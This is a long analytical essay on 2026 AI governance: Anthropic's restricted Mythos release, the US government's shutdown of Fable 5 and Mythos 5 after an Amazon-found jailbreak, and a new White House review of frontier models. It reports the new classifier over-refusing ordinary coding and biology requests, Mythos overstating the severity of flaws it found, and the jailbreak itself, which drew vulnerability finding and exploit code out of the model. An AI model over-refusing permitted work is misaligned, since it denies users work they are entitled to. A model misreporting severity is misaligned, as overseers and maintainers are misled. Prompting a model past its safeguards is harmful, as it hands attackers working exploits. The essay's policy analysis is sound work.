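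The security technologist Bruce Schneier disputed that claim in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said it was not true that Mythos found flaws better than other models. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Mythos is too dangerous for the public* also reported that researchers lacked the access needed to check the company's performance claims.

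Some of the evidence supports him. On AISI's easier, isolated exercises, Mythos Preview did about as well as other leading models, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* The model also overstated the severity of some flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) looks at 27 flaws listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, but only one kept that rating after independent scorers and the software's maintainers assessed them. In one case, an attacker would already have needed a privileged internal password.

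Other evidence fits his view less well. Anthropic gave its models 250 attempts to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and Opus 4.6 twice. Anthropic ran this test itself, with some of the browser's defences removed, and nobody has replicated it. But Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser while testing Mythos. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but that probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Mythos Preview seems to have been a real advance, mainly at writing exploits and carrying out long attacks, but a less frightening one than its own severity ratings implied.

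Within weeks of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, OpenAI had a model in roughly the same range. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI had estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded this trend.

### Choosing who may defend themselves

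According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator could have required Anthropic to hold the model back, and no government could have stopped its release. The same was true of Anthropic's choice of partners. If one company has the best tool for finding flaws, its choice of partners affects whose systems get repaired first and whose stay open to attack. The objection is that choosing them is a political decision, which no private company has standing to make.

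Suppose a company picks partners in order to strengthen democracies. Anthropic uses similar language in its announcement, where it calls these attacks a security priority for democratic states and says that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. Such a company first has to decide which countries are democratic enough. Political scientists have argued for decades about how to measure that, and it is especially hard to judge an elected government that may be dismantling its courts. If the company decides that an ally has gone too far, it has to consider cutting off the people who protect that country's power grid. Where two rival governments claim the same country, protecting one side's ministries helps that side win, but refusing both favours whichever is already stronger. A powerful neighbour may also press a small democracy to share its access. Skill at training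 models does not qualify a company to settle these questions, and the people affected by its decisions can't vote it out.

Even if an American company asks only who can best defend important software, it will naturally think first of the software its own customers run, while a citizen of Ghana might consider the national cybersecurity agency the most important defender. By June, Anthropic was saying that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. Favoring such partners is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few places, but an attack that shut down every hospital in Norway would fall far short of that figure, because the country has fewer than six million people.

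Anthropic's defenders can reply that no public body was in a position to choose. The European Union could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August. California's law and New York's, which had not yet taken effect, require developers to disclose what their models can do but don't let regulators halt a release. AISI had people who could test a model, but no agency had both the staff and the mandate to rank thousands of organisations by how badly they need protection. This is a good reason for Anthropic to have acted in April but, as with Simmons's answer to Kant, it doesn't give the company a right to keep making the decision. Anthropic partly concedes this, since its announcement suggests that the work might ideally belong to an independent body that brings together private and public organisations.

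Delay was also risky. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. A legislature could easily have spent that whole period creating a selection board, leaving the flaws unfixed. But urgency is a much better excuse for a hurried list in April than for a later list that lacks published criteria or an outsider who can review rejections, since a company could arrange both within weeks.

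### Refusing everyone and admitting some

The simplest defense of Anthropic's decisions is that a developer may decline to sell. This justifies not releasing the model to everyone, but it is a weaker justification for releasing it to some users.

A company that refuses everyone access to a model needs a reason to think that general release would be dangerous. It treats all outsiders alike, and it can release the model later if it turns out to be wrong. If it admits some people, it still needs that reason for refusing the rest, but it also needs a reason for admitting JPMorganChase before another bank. Its choice changes outsiders' positions relative to each other, because if access makes one bank harder to rob, thieves may target another.

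Giving partners access also creates a risk that refusing everyone would not, because each new partner is another way for access to leak. Just Security notes that within weeks of the announcement, reports emerged that a group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos. People who were denied access were exposed to that risk too, without having agreed to it.

Selective access can still help the people it leaves out. When Microsoft repairs Windows, everyone who uses Windows can install the repair, including the Norwegian hospitals. Giving Microsoft or the Linux Foundation access is therefore easy to defend to people without access, who are better off than if nobody had the model. It is harder to defend giving access to a bank that uses the model on its own internal systems, because the repairs mostly protect the bank and its customers.

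Refusing to give anyone the model would not have been neutral either. Anthropic already knew about thousands of flaws in other people's software, and keeping quiet about them would have been indefensible. It could report flaws without sharing the model, as it did for much open-source software. But it couldn't search the private code of Apple or Cisco without their permission, so those companies had to either give it access to the code or search the code themselves with the model.

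Giving a selected group access to a model needs more justification than refusing everyone, though it may still be the better decision. The company has to show that the benefits reach people outside the group, and it should publish its criteria and give rejected applicants some way to contest the result. Anthropic had a strong case that the benefits would reach others. By June it had said something about its criteria, but its announcements don't describe an appeal process.

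### Ball's case for private verifiers

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan while working at the White House, took the model's danger seriously but was not surprised by it. He considered the model about on trend for its size and computing power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he asks whether governments should take control of such models and argues against the two most obvious ways of doing so.

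He argues that if the Pentagon or another agency nationalised the frontier companies, it would lose much of the talent and money that keep them ahead. Foreign nationals make up as much as half of their research staff, and a secret government project might not be able to employ them. Taxpayers would also have to pay hundreds of billions of dollars or more for data centres, which many Americans dislike even when private companies pay for them. And the country needs these models to spread through the economy, since they are commercial software as well as potential weapons.

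He also rejects a licensing agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Frontier AI creates so many kinds of risk that he doubts one agency could understand them all. The AI industry and its opponents would both pressure the agency, and it would hold too much power over such a basic technology.

Ball also favours some oversight of the companies. He proposes a national transparency standard for the most serious risks, such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and money for testing at federal agencies including CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. He would add a network of private organisations to check that AI developers' safeguards and security match their claims, much as auditors check a company's accounts. Groups such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Apollo Research already do some of this work.

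Such inspectors would be a good answer to Schneier's complaint that outsiders had to trust Anthropic. They could have examined the unpublished flaws in confidence and reported whether the company was exaggerating. But Ball does not propose letting them stop a release, so a company could pass an honest inspection and then sell a dangerous model to anyone. Just Security's article instead proposes letting regulators test a model before its release and pause it if it crosses a set threshold of harm. Ball's worry about breadth applies less to that proposal, since a regulator with a few defined thresholds doesn't need to understand every use of AI. His worry about concentrated power is more serious, though it also applies to Anthropic's position in April.

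Neither proposal would have much effect on the choice of partners. Ball's inspectors would check claims about safety, and Just Security's regulator would step in only when a developer wanted to make a model broadly available. Anthropic could have run Project Glasswing much the same way under either scheme.

### Wider access

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. They were based in more than 15 countries, and some were in power, water and healthcare, sectors Anthropic had missed earlier. CyberScoop reported that President Trump signed an executive order on AI security hours later. The same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which made the successor model, Mythos 5, broadly available with its riskier cyber abilities blocked, and the US government briefly had both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 switched off.

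In August Anthropic found a way to share some of the benefit without sharing the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which Mythos 5 works in the background and the customer receives only a list of flaws or a suggested patch (a repair to the code). A customer who can't give the model instructions can't easily tell it to write an exploit. This weakens the case for limiting access to a few organisations, because many more can get the defensive results with less risk of misuse.

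On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three tiers. Individual researchers and maintainers can apply to the lowest tier for defensive work. The middle tier, open only to organisations, also allows authorised mock attacks. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the top tier has the fewest restrictions, covers systems such as power grids and flight control, and admits only members that Anthropic and the US government have vetted together. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier. The US government therefore now helps make the most sensitive decisions about access, but a foreign grid operator that it turns away has no vote in US elections. The models also kept improving, and Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported a new version on 10 November.

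### What the head start repaired

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, well within the promised 90 days. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that the difficulty was now checking and repairing them. Outsiders can follow that work only for open-source software, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals.

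| Open-source flaws, running totals | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates the model reported | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (some unchecked) | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them, up from 6% in May. This is slow progress, and most of the candidate flaws have had no outside review.

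VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted only 217 fixes, 15 of them new since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) found that the 217 are only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's total of 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix. VulnCheck also took a jump in duplicates, from 2 to 1,670, as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice. The jump therefore reflects sloppy bookkeeping and doesn't show that the flaws went unfixed until someone else found them.

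VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with discovering, and concluded that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but attackers would also have exploited few flaws if defenders had made good use of a head start.

VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Of 34 published reports on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, its maintainers rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had nine still to assess. In October Anthropic launched a free scanning service that projects can choose to join. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that a shortage of people to validate the findings remains the bottleneck.

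The partners report finding far more, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that this count comes from only 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches by October. If each patch fixes one flaw, that is about 7% of the flaws the partners and Anthropic had found. Companies often repair their own software quietly, so outsiders can't check these figures, and the true number of fixes could be a good deal higher.

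Access to Mythos may have mattered less than having enough engineers to act on its findings. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes this to customers fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. If that explanation is right, $4 million in donations looks small beside $100 million in credits for using Mythos.

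Defenders did get a head start, and some used it well, but much of the repair work was unfinished when the head start began to run out. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (Help Net Security, 2026) points out that the company was still holding some serious reports that had already passed the 90-day limit.

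## Claude Fable 5, June 2026: a government has a released model switched off

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two newest frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. In April the company itself had decided who could use Mythos Preview, but this time the government overruled it on a model that was already on sale. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that the United States had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model in public use.

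### From launch to return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the launch.

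Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs what happened next. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every laboratory's frontier models. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said the deadline was 90 minutes. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. both models were offline.

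Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick restored some customers' access to Mythos 5 by dropping the licence requirement for a list of organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports this change and says that his department had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted. The permission also covered the listed organisations' foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

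### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Export controls usually keep things like weapons parts and advanced chips out of hostile countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it also cover technology. Commerce can act without publishing a rule by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. As Just Security notes, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the Mythos or Fable models to any country or any foreign person.

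The regulations also have a "deemed export" rule. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign person who is in the United States, the rule counts this as sending the technology to the country that person comes from. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, such as a Canadian working in Seattle on a temporary visa. Some of Anthropic's staff were foreign persons under this definition.

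Checking passports at sign-up would not have been enough to comply with the restriction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that it could also apply to a customer's foreign employees and contractors, and to any software that passed their requests to the model through an API. One business account may serve thousands of people whom Anthropic never meets. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, so the company had little choice but to switch the models off.

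Lutnick's authority to do this is far from clear. A hosted model's user sends a question to a server and gets an answer back, but the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release" of technology under the regulations. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can extract some of the technology by training their own models on Fable's answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from the version that computers run, which the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes.

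Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is somewhat more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the legal framework was at least plausible, since some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. This argument would support a control on dangerous answers better than a ban on all foreign use, unless Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest. He also points out that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Legislators probably would not have needed that bill if Commerce clearly had the power already.

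Lutnick also chose an odd regulation. It concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied it to the whole world. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with court decisions that protect published computer code as speech. The government had to persuade a judge before it could stop a magazine article in 1979, but this time it stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users by letter, and anyone who objected had to go to court afterwards.

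In its reply to the order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. It objected that the order had not followed such a process.

### What Amazon found, and what weaker models could do

In his letter, Lutnick said the danger was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, but he gave no details of the evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly its AI czar, gave the fullest public account from the administration's side in a post on X the next day. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the administration then acted "reluctantly". He also claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable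 and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

Officials had other reasons to distrust the company. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. There were also reports that a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak. Nobody publicly explained the evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

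Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gave a very different account on the evening of the order. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that every developer's safeguards have gaps of this kind, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

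The two accounts of the supposed refusal may be closer than they look. According to Nolan, Amodei did argue with officials instead of withdrawing the model. But the eventual fix was a new filter, which Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested in 90 minutes. If that really was the deadline, withdrawing the model was the only realistic way to comply with the demand to fix or withdraw it. Senior officials say they spent hours asking for cooperation first, but that still isn't long enough to train much.

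The jailbreak's importance depends largely on what it added to an attacker's existing options. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration code, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models.

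If this is right, the marginal risk from what Amazon found was close to zero. But Anthropic made the comparison when it was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted its best product back. The comparison also covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show that the same jailbreak would have failed on harder ones, although Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. The company's description of the whole episode as routine defensive work is a little generous. Its later list of what Fable 5 should refuse includes developing exploits, so the safeguards seem to have let through something they were meant to stop, even if Haiku could do it too.

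Outside opinion mostly supported Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, and CyberScoop reported that specialists thought nobody had shown a way to reach the dangerous new capabilities. Some signatories were not neutral, since they worked for companies such as Nvidia, a Glasswing partner. But many of them find software flaws for a living and would gain little if criminals could find them faster.

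CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could have settled much of this. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the fix and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the original safeguards too, that is awkward for the department, which had the model switched off. But this is Anthropic's summary, and outsiders can't easily check it. Shortly before the episode, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

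### Was the order proportionate?

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a four-step proportionality test when a government restricts people's rights. The restriction must have a proper aim and be likely to achieve it. There must be no milder measure that would work as well, and the benefit must outweigh the harm. American courts would judge Lutnick's order by other rules, but the four steps are a good way to examine whether his reasons were adequate, which is a separate question from whether he had the power to issue it.

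Keeping a hacking tool away from hostile intelligence services is a proper aim. People doubted that it was the real one because the administration had spent months punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who wants private inspectors for AI companies, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, as NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported. But that ruling was about the supply-chain designation, so it proves nothing about Lutnick's motives. Sacks denied any connection, and an official said other companies were treated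 differently because their models had not reached Mythos's level. The government also ended the controls in under three weeks, which suggests that it was not pursuing a vendetta. The order probably passes this step.

Whether the order was likely to work depends heavily on the marginal-risk evidence. It stopped people from using Fable 5, but if officials feared that Chinese intelligence would do what Amazon's researchers had done, Chinese intelligence could still do it with Kimi K2.7, which the US government could not switch off. The order makes more sense if officials feared that the jailbreak was a first step towards Mythos-level hacking, because no public model offered that capability. It is harder to see why a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards required switching off Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to chosen partners. Concerns about some of those partners might explain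 it, but removing them would have addressed those concerns.

The order is weakest on whether milder measures could have been used instead. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, lists several responses short of cutting off the public, including patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, and limiting access to people whose identity the developer has verified. Anthropic could probably have widened its existing filters within days, though they would then have refused more harmless requests. It also kept 30 days of customers' data for Fable 5 so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and officials could have asked it to search those records for the Chinese-linked group. Commerce could have limited the order to the countries that the regulation is about. A competent intelligence service could have evaded that limit by disguising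 its location, but Anthropic could at least have tried to comply without cutting off its American customers.

The shutdown harmed defenders who were using the models to repair software, among others. The disruption was smaller than the number of users suggests, because Anthropic's other models stayed online. Most customers could still use Opus 4.8, which for many kinds of work is probably only modestly worse than Fable 5. The benefit of the shutdown also depended on how much more the withdrawn models could do than others, and Anthropic found no difference on the tasks in Amazon's report. Unless the government had better evidence than it has shown anyone, the benefit was not worth 18 days of disruption.

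### The case for acting first

Lutnick did not have Anthropic's comparison on 12 June, or at least had no independent confirmation of it. The best defence of the order is that a reasonable official should issue it when, on a Friday evening, he has a warning from Amazon, a developer insisting that nothing is wrong, and no time to run tests.

Anthropic itself had said in April that a model of this class was too dangerous for general release. CNAS also notes that, according to Fable 5's documentation, AISI had built one jailbreak within hours and within days had extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out on its own. An official could reasonably suspect that Amazon had found only part of a larger problem. If so, each extra day would let attackers collect exploits that they would keep after the flaw was fixed, whereas the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown by letting Anthropic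 switch the model back on.

Suppose that leaving the model online would do harm H each day if the jailbreak is serious, that switching it off costs C each day, and that p is the probability that it is serious. Ignoring other options, switching it off is worthwhile as long as

p × H > C, or p > C / H.

If H is 50 times C, the model should go offline whenever p, the chance of a serious jailbreak, is above 2%. Officials could easily have thought it was higher than that on the Friday. But as with the judge's fear of annihilation in the hydrogen bomb case, an official can justify nearly anything by imagining a large enough H, so the argument depends on evidence about p, which was quick to get. Once someone has watched Haiku 4.5 write the same demonstration, p should fall a long way. If it falls to 0.5%, H has to be at least 200 times C to justify taking the model offline.

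The argument therefore supports a shutdown of a few days, not an open-ended order. Testers would work through the weekend, and the order would lapse on a set date unless their results were bad. The argument is also weaker if the government did approve the launch, because its own testers had helped attack the safeguards and should have known that narrow jailbreaks existed, as Anthropic had said publicly at launch.

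### The people who could not object

People abroad lost Fable 5 through a decision they had no part in. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using it. The UK government asked for an exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Even AISI, which had helped test the safeguards and was still evaluating the models, lost access. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit the following week, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that they did not discuss the order.

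Americans had more options, though not many. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter published by the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, and whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a small Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government. Legion depends on Anthropic's models and has Canadian developers working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The developers' loss reached an American court because their employer was American.

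A defender of the order can argue that none of these foreigners had a right to Fable 5. Every government controls some exports, and a French company is no more entitled to an American AI model than the French air force is to an American fighter jet. Lutnick's order also formally bound only Anthropic. Simmons defines legitimacy as a right to impose duties, and on that account Lutnick needed no authority over anyone in Lyon because he imposed no duty there.

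That would be a good answer to someone who had never had access. A hospital that has built a model into its work and loses it overnight is in a different position, because it took on the model in good faith from a willing seller. It seems to have a claim to be told why, to get some notice when the danger allows it, and to have its side considered, even if only afterwards in urgent cases. It doesn't follow that its government should have a veto. If every allied country could block an American security order, few orders would survive, and those blocked would include good ones that protect people in those same countries. A French hospital may depend on Fable 5 and also be the next target of somebody who has jailbroken it, and nobody consulted the French about which risk worried them more.

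People outside the US were also the last to regain access. The 26 June permission covered a set of US organisations, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cited a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give AISI its next model for pre-release testing, although similar American bodies received it.

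Several European politicians concluded that their countries needed AI that nobody else could switch off. RUSI describes a British plan for a national frontier model, with the arms maker BAE Systems among the partners. It also expects poorer countries to rely more on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. If that happens, the next American order of this kind will affect fewer people, including fewer of its intended targets.

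### What Anthropic changed before the return

The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8. Since Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, the safety gain on Amazon's examples must be small.

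But the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about restricted coding tasks, and about refusals of basic biology questions, which had nothing to do with Amazon's finding. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent, because a filter with a wide margin is harder to evade, and the new classifier widened that margin further.

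According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, the company went further and offered officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the exact terms remain undisclosed and that they bind no other developer.

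Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports. Yet in his executive order of 2 June, the president had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Officials may have got something close to licensing, without having to ask Congress, by having the model switched off and negotiating its return.

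Part of the problem in June was that there was no agreed way to measure the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from 0 (informative) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four properties and add up the results.

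| Property | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't offer | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
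| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person keeps it secret | It is public |

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak scores 0 overall. Otherwise the total sets a minimum, which assessors can raise but not lower. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before anyone else would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score 0 today, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

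By Anthropic's account of its own tests, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being switched off would also score 0. That score is reasonable if the tests were sound, but it depends almost entirely on one comparison, made by the developer, which has the most to gain from it. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against other companies' models, so that at least the company selling the model would not be the one assessing it. They would have to do this quickly for the results to inform an urgent decision.

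The scale also has a weakness common to all measures of marginal risk, which is that each release raises the baseline for the next. It can show that singling out Fable 5 was unreasonable, but not that the general level of risk is acceptable. Jassy seems to have had something like this in mind when he told Bessent he was worried about all the frontier models.

### Switching a hosted model off and on again

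Anthropic removed the model from public use worldwide less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, and restored it on its own platforms the day after receiving permission. It could do this because the weights had never left servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have undone the release when the letter arrived.

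Even so, the model's return did not fully reverse the shutdown. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and all customers got a more restrictive version than the one they had lost. Users kept whatever they had obtained from Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June. If the rumours about a Chinese-linked group were true, that includes anything the group had found by then.

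A hosted model is easy to switch back on, which makes a mistaken shutdown less harmful but may also tempt officials to order one on weaker evidence. In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm now advises companies that buy AI services to have a second model ready and write into their contracts who pays if the government switches the first one off.

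## GPT-5.6 and the White House review, from June 2026: the executive decides case by case

OpenAI had planned to release its new frontier model, GPT-5.6, to the public on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the order that took Fable 5 offline. The US government asked it to hold back, and OpenAI gave the model only to a small group of approved customers until 9 July. This time no official issued an order. President Trump had told several agencies earlier in June to design a voluntary review of new models, and they were still working on it. They finished in August and decided to keep the rules secret.

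### What Trump signed on 2 June

An executive order is a president's instruction to his own agencies. It can direct how officials use their existing powers, but it can't impose new duties on companies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about protecting computer systems from attack.

Its third section, on new models, gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides which models are covered. The threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would not be covered.

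The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. The arrangement is much like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, except that the government helps pick the members.

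The government's 30 days under the order end when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that, and all of GPT-5.6's public delay came then. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and Trump put off signing it amid industry worries about overregulation.

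Trump also included a clause saying that the section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security points out that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order cites none. The clause covers only its own section, and another part of the order preserves every agency's existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could still use export controls against Anthropic ten days later. Since the order creates no rights enforceable in court, a company that felt forced into the review could not sue the government for breaking its promise that the review was voluntary.

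### The thirteen-day wait

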